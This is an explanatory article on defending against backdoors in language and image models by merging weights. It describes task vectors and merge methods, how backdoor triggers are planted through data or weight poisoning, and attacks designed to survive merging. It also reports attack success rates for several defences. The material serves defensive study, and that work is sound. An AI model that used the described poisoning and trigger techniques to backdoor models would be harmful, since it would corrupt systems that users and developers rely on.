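# Removing backdoors by merging models, and merge methods that resist backdoored ingredients

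## Model merging, backdoors and the defender's two situations

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network, usually without further training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a secret signal, the trigger. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, found that merging a backdoored language model with other models removes most of the backdoor's effect. But Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, built a backdoor for an attacker who expects the merge, and it still worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs after merging. A defender who wants to use merging therefore has to know what kind of attacker to assume and what a merge does to the weights.

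### Task vectors and the merge formula

Most developers start from a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Many fine-tuned models therefore share a base. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that by late 2022 the model repository Hugging Face held over 3,000 models fine-tuned from the same version of BERT, an early language model. Because such models share an architecture and a starting point, each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the others.

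It is a little surprising that averaging corresponding weights gives anything usable, since training can end in many different and incompatible solutions. The usual explanation, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, adopt from earlier work, is that models fine-tuned from one base tend to stay in the same low-error region of weight space, so that points between them also have low error. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on the same task with different training settings. The plain average of all 72 reached 79.97% accuracy, slightly under the best single model at 80.38%, while a "greedy" average, which admits a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03%. (That admission test uses ordinary inputs, so a backdoored model with good accuracy would pass it.)

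A model's task vector is its fine-tuned weights minus its base weights, which is the change that fine-tuning made. Ilharco and colleagues showed that these vectors can be usefully added and subtracted. Adding the vectors of two image tasks to the base model gave one model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

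The general merge formula, in the form given in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

where θ stands for a full set of weights, τᵢ is the task vector of model i, and λᵢ is its merging coefficient.

Suppose a toy network has two weights, with base values (1, 1), and three models fine-tuned from it have the task vectors A = (0.6, 0), B = (0, 0.9) and C = (0.3, −0.6). With every coefficient at 1/3, the scaled vectors add up to (0.3, 0.1), so the merged weights are (1.3, 1.1). Averaging the fine-tuned weights directly, (1.6, 1), (1, 1.9) and (1.3, 0.4), gives the same result. If C is the suspect model, merging shrinks its change to the second weight from −0.6 to −0.2, and B's change of +0.3 outweighs it. The defender can reduce C's influence further by cutting its coefficient to 0.1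 and leaving the others at 1/3, which gives merged weights of (1.23, 1.24).

### How merge methods set the contributions

Weight averaging (WAG) gives each of n models the coefficient 1/n. Task arithmetic multiplies every task vector by the same coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues tuned this coefficient on held-out data, but a fixed 0.3 has become a common default, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *AdaMerging* that 0.3 worked best for eight image tasks. The difference matters for security because a malicious model has a coefficient of 0.1 in an average of ten models, but 0.3 under task arithmetic with the default, regardless of how many models are merged.

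Two further methods filter the task vectors before combining them. TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, works in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector, keeping only its largest entries (the default is the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive and negative movements across the models, and elect the sign with the larger total.
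3. Average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign, then scale the result by a common coefficient.

On the toy example, TIES without trimming and with a coefficient of 1 gives (1.45, 1.9). It drops C's change of −0.6 to the second weight because B outvoted it. But C's change to the first weight now contributes 0.15, compared with 0.1 under plain averaging. Because TIES drops changes whose sign is outvoted, a malicious update that agrees in sign with the honest ones gets more weight than it would under plain averaging.

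*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). With p at 0.9, one entry in ten is kept, at ten times its size. The resulting task vectors can then be combined with any other merge method. Yu and colleagues found that language models often tolerate this with little loss in performance, which they attribute to the rescaling keeping the expected output of each linear layer unchanged. The same algebra applies to whatever part of an update carries a backdoor, so there is no reason to expect random dropping by itself to affect the backdoor more than the rest of the update.

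The remaining methods compute the contributions from data. Fisher merging (Matena and Raffel, 2021, *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*) takes a separate weighted average for each parameter. A model counts for more where its Fisher information is high, which is roughly where a small change in the parameter would change the model's predictions a lot. RegMean (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022, *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*) solves a regression problem for each linear layer, so that the merged layer's outputs are as close as possible to those of each original model on that model's own data. AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector, by making the merged model's predictions on unlabelled inputs as confident as possible. Other methods search for good merges by trial, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes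 evolutionary versions guided by validation performance.

Fisher merging and RegMean are awkward for a defender because both need statistics computed on each model's training data. In the setting that Jin and colleagues describe, the people who trained the models supply those statistics along with the weights, so a malicious contributor could influence how much their own model counts in the merge.

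All of these methods lower accuracy when the tasks differ. On Yadav and colleagues' image tasks, separately fine-tuned small vision transformers averaged 90.5%. Merging them gave 65.8% with plain averaging, 68.3% with Fisher merging, 70.1% with tuned task arithmetic, 71.8% with RegMean and 73.6% with tuned TIES. Yang and colleagues report 80.1% for AdaMerging on eight tasks, compared with 88.9% for joint training on all the data.

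### Backdoors and triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger and a target label, which is the answer the model should give whenever the trigger is present. The two main methods are data poisoning and weight poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the target, so the model learns the association during ordinary training. In weight poisoning, the attacker directly alters the weights of a trained model. The publisher of a backdoored model may not be the attacker, since anyone who trains on a poisoned public dataset can release one without knowing it.

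Arora and colleagues tested five text attacks, usually poisoning 20% of the training data but in some runs as little as 1%. Later work on merging often uses the same attacks. The table shows how each attack changes the film review "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant".

| Attack | Trigger | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Rare, meaningless words at random positions | "tq" appears after "affair" |
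| InsertSent | One fixed sentence | "I watched this movie" follows the review |
| Syntactic (Hidden Killer) | An unusual sentence structure, produced by paraphrase | "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant" |
| LWS | A learned pattern of word substitutions | "it" becomes "sediment" and "hits" becomes "touches" |
| BITE | Several ordinary words that the training data links to the target label | "not just another", "maybe even" and "really feels" enter the sentence |

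The first two triggers are out-of-place text that a careful reader could delete. The other three are spread through the wording, so a filter that looks for odd words has much less to detect.

The standard trigger for image models is a patch. Zhang and colleagues describe it by a mask, which marks the patch's position, and a pattern, which replaces the pixels under the mask. The experiments in *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) use a patch that covers 1% of the pixels. It may be a fixed design, such as a white square, or a pattern that the attacker has optimised against the base model.

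### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. These inputs normally have a different true label, so a correct answer counts as a failed attack. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants both to be high, because people are unlikely to download a model that performs badly. A defender wants to lower the ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. The names vary somewhat between papers. Pawlak and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for a merge of clean models, and call the same measurement "backdoored accuracy" when one ingredient is malicious.

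An ASR means little unless we know what a model without a backdoor scores on the same inputs. This benign baseline is often well above zero. On SST-2, the film-review dataset the example comes from, Arora and colleagues measured a clean model's ASR at 3.8% for InsertSent, 8.6% for BadNet, 16.8% for Syntactic, 21.5% for LWS and 41.4% for BITE.

Part of the reason is ordinary error. When a task has only two labels, every mistake on an example from the other class produces the target label and looks like a successful attack. This probably explains most of the ASR on OLID, a dataset of offensive and inoffensive tweets, where a clean model has an ASR of 33.3% even with BadNet's meaningless trigger words. On AG News, which has four topics, the average over the five attacks is only 2.1%. The rest comes from the triggers themselves. Paraphrases and substitutions damage the evidence for the true label,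 and BITE adds words that already point towards the target, so a clean model that follows them is classifying the text more or less as it was trained to.

The baseline is the practical floor for a defence. An ASR of 45% after cleaning would be close to complete success against BITE on SST-2 but a failure on AG News, where the clean model scores 3.9% on the same attack. The floor can be zero for chatbots that generate free text. When the attacker's goal is to make the model output a particular malicious string, a clean model should not produce that string, and Arora and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.0%.

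### Cleaning one model, or combining many

Defenders face backdoors in model merging in two situations, and a method that suits one may be useless in the other. In the first, the defender has a single suspect model, such as a sentiment classifier from a public repository, and merges it with other models to remove any backdoor. In the second, the defender wants to combine the abilities of several models from outside contributors, one of which may be malicious. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of the second situation, a developer who downloads well-performing models from an open platform and a group of companies that pool models trained on private data.

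A small calculation shows why it helps to merge a suspect model with others trained for the same task. Pawlak and colleagues define the backdoor vector b as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The suspect's task vector is then a clean task vector plus b, and its merging coefficient scales both. If the defender averages the suspect with n−1 clean models for the same task, every model contributes a version of the useful update, so the skill survives at about full strength while b shrinks to b/n. If the other models do different tasks, only the suspect supplies its skill, and merging weakens the skill and the backdoor together. A defender who needs that skill therefore cannot simply lower the coefficient. Networks are not linear, so shrinking the backdoor vector to a tenth of its size need not reduce the ASR to a tenth.

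In the second situation, the contributors sometimes all work on the same task. Pawlak and colleagues focus on this case, and they consider it harder to make a backdoor survive there.

What a defender has to work with also differs:

| | Cleaning a suspect model | Combining models for their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | One known model | Any contributor, or none |
| Partner models | Public models with the same base and the same task, sometimes only one or two | The other contributions, often for different tasks |
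| Clean data | Unnecessary for plain averaging | Often a small held-out or unlabelled set, used to choose coefficients |
| Knowledge of trigger and target label | None | None |
| Under the defender's control | The partners and the coefficients | The merge method and the coefficients |
| Success | ASR near the benign baseline, with accuracy kept on one task | The same, with accuracy kept on every task |

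The defender cannot see the training data of outside models in either case, or assume that the partner models are free of backdoors. Arora and colleagues allow partner models with their own backdoors, provided that the triggers differ.

The one assumption both situations share is that the base model is trusted. The merge formula adds the base weights in full, with no scaling coefficient. If the base contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, every model built from it has the same backdoor, and averaging any number of them will not dilute it.

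## Averaging a suspect model with other models

Most ways of removing a backdoor need data, either the poisoned training set or enough clean examples to retrain the model. Someone who downloads a classifier from a public repository often has neither. Arora and colleagues, who published their method in the Findings of ACL in August 2024, proposed a procedure that needs only other models:

1. Collect models that have the suspect model's architecture and do the same task.
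2. Average all the weights, including the suspect's.
3. Deploy the average instead of the suspect.

Ordinary weight averaging between the suspect model and other models for the same task should dilute any backdoor and leave their shared skill intact. The defender does not need to train anything or know whether the suspect model has a backdoor.

The partner models must share the suspect's task, including its set of outputs. A two-label sentiment classifier therefore cannot be cleaned by averaging it with a four-topic news classifier, even if both started from the same base model.

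The idea of mixing weights to remove a backdoor slightly predates the work of Arora and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to propose merging for this purpose. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reset a random share of a backdoored BERT model's weights to their base values, then fine-tuned the result on a small clean dataset (64 examples in their sentiment experiments). Together with resetting the embeddings of 200 suspicious words, this lowered the average ASR on SST-2 from 100% to 16.6% and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also cite work from 2020 that looked for clean weights on a path between two backdoored models. Arora and colleagues' method needs no clean data or retraining, but the defender must find other models to merge with the suspect one.

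Later methods try to reduce that burden. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) say that averaging typically needs three to six related models. They instead swap whole modules between models, which can be done with as few as two. In *Lethe* (2025), the defender uses a small amount of clean data to train a clean model to merge with the suspect one. Averaging is still the simplest method and takes very little compute. Li and colleagues timed a merge of two models at 10 seconds.

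### One partner or five

For their main experiment, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 once for each of five attacks, poisoning 20% of the training data with "negative" as the target label. They trained a sixth model on clean data. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for different merges of these six models.

| Attack | Suspect alone | Suspect and one benign model | All five backdoored models | All six models | Benign baseline |
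|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging the suspect model with one benign model halves the backdoor vector, but the attacks still succeeded on between 34.7% and 66.1% of triggered inputs. InsertSent's success rate fell by 65 points and LWS's by only 32, although both started near 100%, so a defender who does not know the attack cannot predict how much averaging with one benign model will help.

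With all six models in the merge, the ASR was between 3.9% and 47.5%. The upper figure is for BITE, which has a baseline of 41.4%. LWS has the largest remaining gap from its baseline, at 10.5 points, and InsertSent has almost none. The merged models' accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 92.7% and 93.1%, slightly better than that of the backdoored models on their own (91.9% to 92.8%).

Deploying a model known to be benign would be simpler and safer than merging it with a backdoored one, so merging the pairs makes sense only if the defender does not know which model is benign. The table's most interesting result is therefore the merge of the five backdoored models. It contains no clean model, but it resisted every trigger far better than the model that carried that trigger. Adding the benign model as a sixth ingredient lowered the average ASR only from 25.5% to 23.1%.

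It is also a favourable case for the defender. Each suspect model has a coefficient of 1/5, or 1/6 once the benign model is added, and each has a different trigger, so for any one trigger the other models act more or less as clean models. If two of the six shared a backdoor, its combined coefficient would be 1/3 instead of 1/6, and Li and colleagues point out that averaging then protects only as well as it would with fewer models. This can happen without coordination, since two people who train on the same poisoned public dataset will publish models with the same trigger.

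How far the suspect's coefficient falls seems to matter even when the attacker plans for a merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such backdoor had an ASR of 91.67% under plain averaging with two models and 0% with seven.

### Comparison with four other defences

Arora and colleagues compared the six-model merge with four existing defences. Two of them work on the training data:

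- Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) starts from a small set of training examples that are probably poisoned and makes the model unlearn them, by adjusting the weights so that its error on them rises.
- Z-Defense, which He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, introduced, deletes training examples that contain suspicious words or sentence structures.

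The other two work on the inputs that a finished model receives:

- ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to find words that look out of place in an input, and removes them.
- DAN, from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, compares the model's internal activations on each input with its activations on clean examples, and rejects inputs that are too far away.

Z-Defense relies on the fact that a trigger appears with the target label much more often than chance allows. For a word that occurs in n training examples, its score is

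$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

where p̂ is the share of those examples that have a given label and p is that label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose half of all reviews are negative. A harmless word that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 520 of them negative, has a score of about 1.3. A trigger that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 980 of them negative, scores about 30. He and colleagues treat such extreme scores as signs of a trigger.

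The next table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the five attacks. QNLI is a dataset of questions paired with sentences, and the model must decide whether each sentence contains the answer to its question.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Z-Defense | ONION | DAN | Merging | Benign baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 81.5 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 96.4 | 57.1 | 88.8 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
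| AG News | 91.0 | 51.1 | 40.8 | 57.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 39.2 | 35.5 | 88.5 | 3.2 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

Arora and colleagues write in their abstract that merging "consistently outperforms recent advanced baselines". On these averages, the claim holds for ABL, Z-Defense and ONION but not for DAN. They describe merging as "closely trailing" DAN on OLID and QNLI, but the gap is 23 points on each. Over all four datasets, the average ASR is 19.8% for DAN and 25.7% for merging. Merging has the lowest ASR of the five defences in only 5 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset.

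A better argument for merging is that it never failed badly. In all 20 combinations the merged model stayed within 17.5 points of the benign baseline, while every other defence left the attack almost undisturbed in at least a few cases. Z-Defense left LWS at 94% or more on all four datasets, because substitutions spread over many words leave no single word with an extreme score. ABL tended to work either almost perfectly or hardly at all. On QNLI it brought BadNet down to 0.0% but left InsertSent at 98.9%. DAN left BITE at 79.9% on SST-2 and 74.9% on AG News. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may reasonably prefer a method that does fairly well against all five.

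Arora and colleagues also object that DAN is impractical because it requires knowing the exact number of poisoned and clean inputs in advance. This does not seem right for DAN as Chen and colleagues published it. Their defender uses a small clean validation set to choose a rejection threshold that about 5% of clean inputs fail, and does not need to know how many inputs are poisoned. With this threshold, DAN missed 0.5% of the triggered inputs and rejected 6.0% of the clean ones, averaged over six attacks in their own SST-2 experiments. A much weaker objection is that DAN needs clean data and averaging does not.

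I would put more weight on a different problem with the comparison, which is that the ASR means something else for a filter.

DAN leaves the backdoor in the model and refuses suspicious inputs, and every refusal counts as a failed attack. This is how it gets a 0.0% attack success rate against Syntactic on OLID, where even a clean model gives the target label on 58.3% of the triggered inputs. The benign baseline is a lower limit for methods that repair the model, but a filter can go below it by refusing inputs that a clean model would have got wrong. The drawback is that DAN also refuses some ordinary users' inputs. When He and colleagues used DAN to clean training sets, it discarded between 3.5% and 45.0% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and the attack.

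The merging results in the comparison also rely on five further models for the same task, and the other defences don't have these models. Arora and colleagues say that their method needs no additional resources, but by this they mean data, outside language models and knowledge of the attack.

### What a high baseline does to the score

OLID has the worst ASR after merging, at 50.5%, almost twice the figure for QNLI. Most of that difference comes from the baseline. On OLID the attacker wants offensive tweets to pass as inoffensive, and a clean classifier already lets 42.4% of the triggered ones through. A fairer measure is therefore the share of the ASR above the baseline that merging removes:

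$$r = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{benign}}}$$

This gives 99% for AG News, 94% for SST-2, 87% for QNLI and 85% for OLID. OLID and QNLI are about equally hard by this measure, but QNLI is worse in absolute terms because the merged model is still 11.1 points above the baseline, compared with 8.1 points on OLID.

Of the 50.5%, further merging could remove at most the 8.1 points that the backdoor still contributes. Reducing the other 42.4 points in a moderation filter requires a better classifier.

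### Other models, poisoning rates and merge methods

BERT-base is a small model from 2018. Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model merge with three larger ones, RoBERTa-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The average ASR over the five attacks on SST-2 was 19.1% for RoBERTa and 17.0% for each of the other two, compared with 23.1% for BERT. On QNLI the averages were 14.3% for RoBERTa, 19.0% for Llama 2 and 13.4% for Mistral, compared with 26.5% for BERT. Merging therefore worked at least as well on the larger models. However, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, and they applied it to only two of the matrices in each attention layer. The backdoors in these two models therefore occupied a small part of the network, and the experiment did not test averaging against a backdoor trained into all the weights of a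 model that size.

The poisoning rate made little difference to the merged model. With 1% of the SST-2 training data poisoned, BadNet still had an ASR of 99.7% before merging, and merging lowered this to 13.3%, about the same as at 20% poisoning. For LWS, the merged ASR rose slowly, from 26.8% at 1% poisoning to 32.0% at 20%. BITE at 1% left hardly anything to remove, since the undefended model's ASR was 50.7% and the baseline is 41.4%. Merging lowered it to 43.9%. Arora and colleagues also merged models with different poisoning rates, in 200 random combinations, and saw only moderate variation. Differences in training length matter more, since a suspect trained for longer than its single partner keeps more of its backdoor.

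With six models, the choice of merge method hardly mattered. On SST-2, the average attack success rate was 23.1% for plain averaging, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES. The largest difference was on OLID, where the rate was 47.2% for TIES and 53.3% for Fisher merging.

This is no longer true with two models. When Li and colleagues merged a benign RoBERTa-large model with one that carried the BadNet backdoor, plain averaging left an ASR of 39.3%, DARE 43.2% and TIES 69.2%. The averaging step in TIES probably explains most of this, because it ignores entries that trimming has set to zero. A change that survives trimming only in the backdoored model therefore enters the merge at full strength instead of half. If every model independently kept a fifth of its entries, an entry kept by the suspect model would be missing from a single partner 80% of the time, but from all of five partners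 only 33% of the time. Real models will not be independent, but adding partners should still make this less likely. A defender with a single partner is better off with the plain average than with TIES.

The attacks described so far all poison the training data. Arora and colleagues also tested RIPPLEs, which poisons the weights of a pre-trained model so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. They poisoned BERT using three other review datasets, fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data, and merged the result with the models from the main experiment. They report that the merge neutralised the backdoor.

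Averaging weakened the backdoor in this experiment because the partners came from the ordinary, unpoisoned BERT. The backdoor was part of the suspect's difference from the other models, and averaging shrinks such differences. This result is consistent with the rule that averaging cannot dilute a backdoor in a base model that all the models share. A defender who suspects this kind of attack should check that the partners did not start from the same poisoned weights.

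### Instruction-tuned language models

Classifiers are a narrow test, since most people now use language models that follow instructions and write free text. Arora and colleagues tested three cases with backdoored models of this kind, which other researchers had built.

In the first, a trigger phrase made the model give positive verdicts, such as calling a toxic text non-toxic. Averaging the model with one benign model lowered the share of triggered inputs wrongly classed as positive from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the benign model alone. This is much better than the result for the BERT pairs, where one benign partner left the ASR between 17 and 51 points above the baseline. Arora and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it would be risky to conclude that language models in general need only one partner.

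In the second case, the trigger made the model output a particular malicious string. The backdoored models came from a public competition on detecting such attacks, and Arora and colleagues had no details of how the models were made. Merging with a benign model reduced the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%. The ASR was also 2.0% when the merged model sampled its words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

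The third case was an attack that makes a model mention McDonald's in its answers. Merging lowered the rate from 3.4% to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the benign model. This adds little evidence because the attack was already weak before merging. *BadJudge* (2025) provides stronger support, using models that grade other models' answers. Merging lowered the ASR of backdoored graders to 0% in the setting that gives the attacker the most access, and it preserved their accuracy on clean inputs.

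For the string attack, Arora and colleagues also tested how merging affected the model's general abilities, using four standard benchmarks that cover common sense, predicting the last word of a passage and school science. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | Benign model | Backdoored model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
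| LAMBADA | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

The backdoored model had lost 7.5 points on average, and merging recovered a little over half of that, which is roughly what we should expect from averaging a damaged model with an undamaged one. The merged model did better than the backdoored model but worse than the benign one on all four tests. Here the benign model was the better choice on both safety and ability. Merging would be worth the loss only if the defender could not tell which model was benign, or if the backdoored model had some skill that the benign one lacked.

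## Choosing partner models: how many and which

In the SST-2 experiments, merging six models removed far more of each backdoor than merging the suspect model with one benign partner. Arora and colleagues explain that the backdoor pattern becomes a minority as more models join the merge. That is true, but a defender can't use it to work out how many partners are enough, or why some help much more than others. Answering either question requires knowing how averaging weights affects a model's outputs.

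### Why averaging dilutes a trigger

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so there is no general reason why averaging the weights of two models should average their behaviour. For models fine-tuned from the same base, it comes close. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, merged pairs of such models and looked at the features in each layer, meaning the layer's activations for a given input. The merged model's features were approximately a mix of the two original models' features, in the same proportions as the weights:

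$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_2)$$

Here f^(ℓ)(θ) stands for the features at layer ℓ of a model with weights θ, and α is any proportion between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues call this property Cross-Task Linearity, because it holds even between models for different tasks. They found the same for a plain average of n models:

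$$f^{(\ell)}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\Big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i)$$

At the output layer, averaging the weights of n models is roughly like running all n on the same input and averaging their scores.

Zhou and colleagues observed this property but do not claim that it holds for every network. Their proof for more than two models relies on a conjecture. They tested ordinary models, so applying the property to backdoored models and triggered inputs is an extrapolation. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the approximation gets worse as the models move further apart. But it is good enough to explain most of what follows.

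Take a triggered input whose true label differs from the attacker's target. Let model i's clean margin mᵢ be the amount by which the true label's score exceeds the target's score, leaving out any effect of the trigger. Let s be the amount that the trigger adds to the target's score in the suspect model, and suppose that the trigger has no effect on the partners. The average then has a margin of about

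$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n - s}{n}$$

and the attack fails when this is positive, which happens when the clean margins add up to more than s.

Suppose that every model has a clean margin of 2 and that the trigger shifts the suspect model's output by 5 toward the target label. On its own, the suspect model outputs the target label. Averaging it with one other model reduces the shift to 2.5, which is still above the clean margin, so the attack works. Averaging three models reduces it to 1.67, and the attack fails. If the trigger's shift is 10 instead, five models only produce a tie, and the defender needs six. A backdoor in a small minority of the models can therefore still determine the output if its trigger is strong enough relative to the clean margins.

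The clean margin stays at 2 in this example only because every partner contributes a margin of its own. If the partners favour neither label, averaging shrinks the margin and the trigger's effect by the same factor. With three models, the margin would be 0.67 and the trigger effect 1.67, and the trigger effect would remain larger however many such partners were added. Averaging the suspect model with its own base model would have this problem, since it shrinks the whole task vector, including the part that carries the skill.

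Margins differ across real inputs, so the ASR is roughly the share of inputs whose clean margins add up to less than s. It therefore does not drop from 100% to the baseline at a single value of n. On this reading, BadNet's 59.3% with one benign partner means that its trigger outweighed two clean margins on about half of the reviews or slightly more.

Pawlak and colleagues added a backdoor vector, multiplied by a factor λ, to a clean image classifier and measured the ASR at different values of λ. The ASR rose sharply as λ increased, while accuracy on ordinary images remained stable. Averaging a backdoored model with n−1 clean models for the same task corresponds roughly to a λ of 1/n.

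We should expect a sharp rise if the trigger has to exceed a threshold. Because the rise is sharp, one more partner may make a large difference at some points on the curve and almost none at others. A defender cannot use ordinary test inputs to judge how much of a backdoor is left, because accuracy on them stays stable.

### Partners trained on other data

A defender will often find models trained for the right task but on a different dataset. Arora and colleagues tested this case by training BERT models on clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, then merging them with each backdoored SST-2 model. The table gives the ASR in percent, and its first row repeats the result for one benign SST-2 partner for comparison.

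| Partners | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 | 51.3 |
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 45.6 | 37.7 |
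| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 45.9 | 30.9 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 25.6 |
| Benign baseline | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 | 18.4 |

The IMDB model was almost useless as a single partner, leaving ASR at 99.5% for BadNet and 99.4% for InsertSent. Yet adding it to the Yelp and Amazon models lowered BadNet's ASR from 22.3% to 13.1%. This fits the idea that clean margins add up, since a partner too weak to outweigh the trigger by itself can still contribute to the total. The results for pairs also fit this idea. Yelp and Amazon, the two better single partners, made the best pair against every attack except BITE, where they were 0.3 points behind, and IMDB and Yelp always made the worst pair.

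The number of partners mattered more than their quality. The two weakest partners together left a lower average ASR (48.6%) than Amazon alone (55.7%) or a single partner trained on SST-2 (51.3%). With all three, the average was 25.6%, nearly the same as for the merge of five backdoored SST-2 models. A defender with one mediocre partner should probably add a second before trying to find a better one.

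IMDB did worst even though it consists of film reviews, like SST-2. Yelp reviews are about local businesses and Amazon reviews are about products. One possible reason is length, since SST-2 contains single sentences and IMDB much longer texts. Another is that the standard Yelp and Amazon training sets are many times larger than IMDB's, so those two models may have trained for more steps and moved further from the base. Arora and colleagues do not test either explanation.

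Merging with all three partners, which were trained on other datasets, lowered accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews to between 90.6% and 91.1%, which is 0.8 to 1.9 points below the backdoored models on their own. The merge with IMDB alone scored between 91.0% and 91.7% but left the backdoors mostly intact, which again shows that accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. Arora and colleagues report that TIES did worse than plain averaging with these partners, so the choice of merge method matters more here than it did in the six-model merge.

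Partners trained for an entirely different task give the right answer much less support. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored image classifier with five clean ones, using a coefficient of 0.2 for each model and an attack designed to survive merging. The ASR was 34.9% when all six models were trained for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, and 99.9% when the five partners were trained for other tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs. Missing support probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because this attack's trigger also worked on multi-task merges that contained no backdoored model.

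### Partners of unknown origin

Arora and colleagues trained all the partners in the experiments described so far themselves. They also downloaded eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, all based on the same version of BERT, without detailed information about how their publishers had trained them. Judging by their names, three of the eight were trained on tweets and one on poems. Arora and colleagues merged each of the 28 possible pairs of these classifiers with each backdoored SST-2 model.

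These three-model merges reportedly had a much lower ASR than the backdoored models alone and came close to the benign baseline on BITE. This is encouraging for a defender who can only use what is publicly available. However, BITE is the least demanding of the five attacks because its baseline is high.

The experiment also measured only the triggers that Arora and colleagues had planted, so it could not have revealed a backdoor already present in one of the downloaded models. In an average of three models, such a backdoor would have a coefficient of 1/3, the same as the suspect's. Each downloaded partner therefore adds some risk of a new backdoor, although it also dilutes any backdoors already in the merge.

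### How many partners are enough

Nobody has established how many models are always enough, and Arora and colleagues list the question among the open problems of their method. Li and colleagues' estimate of three to six models describes typical practice. In the toy calculation, the defender needs more than s/m models but cannot measure s without knowing the trigger.

The published results vary as much as this would suggest:

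- In *BadJudge*, the merge that brought the graders' ASR down to 0% combined only two models, both of them poisoned, with a coefficient of 0.5 each.
- Pawlak and colleagues merged one image classifier that had an ordinary patch backdoor with five clean classifiers for the same task. The ASR on CIFAR-100 was 0.25%, so there was practically nothing left to remove.
- The backdoor in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, which an average of seven models removed, still had an ASR above 87.5% with three.
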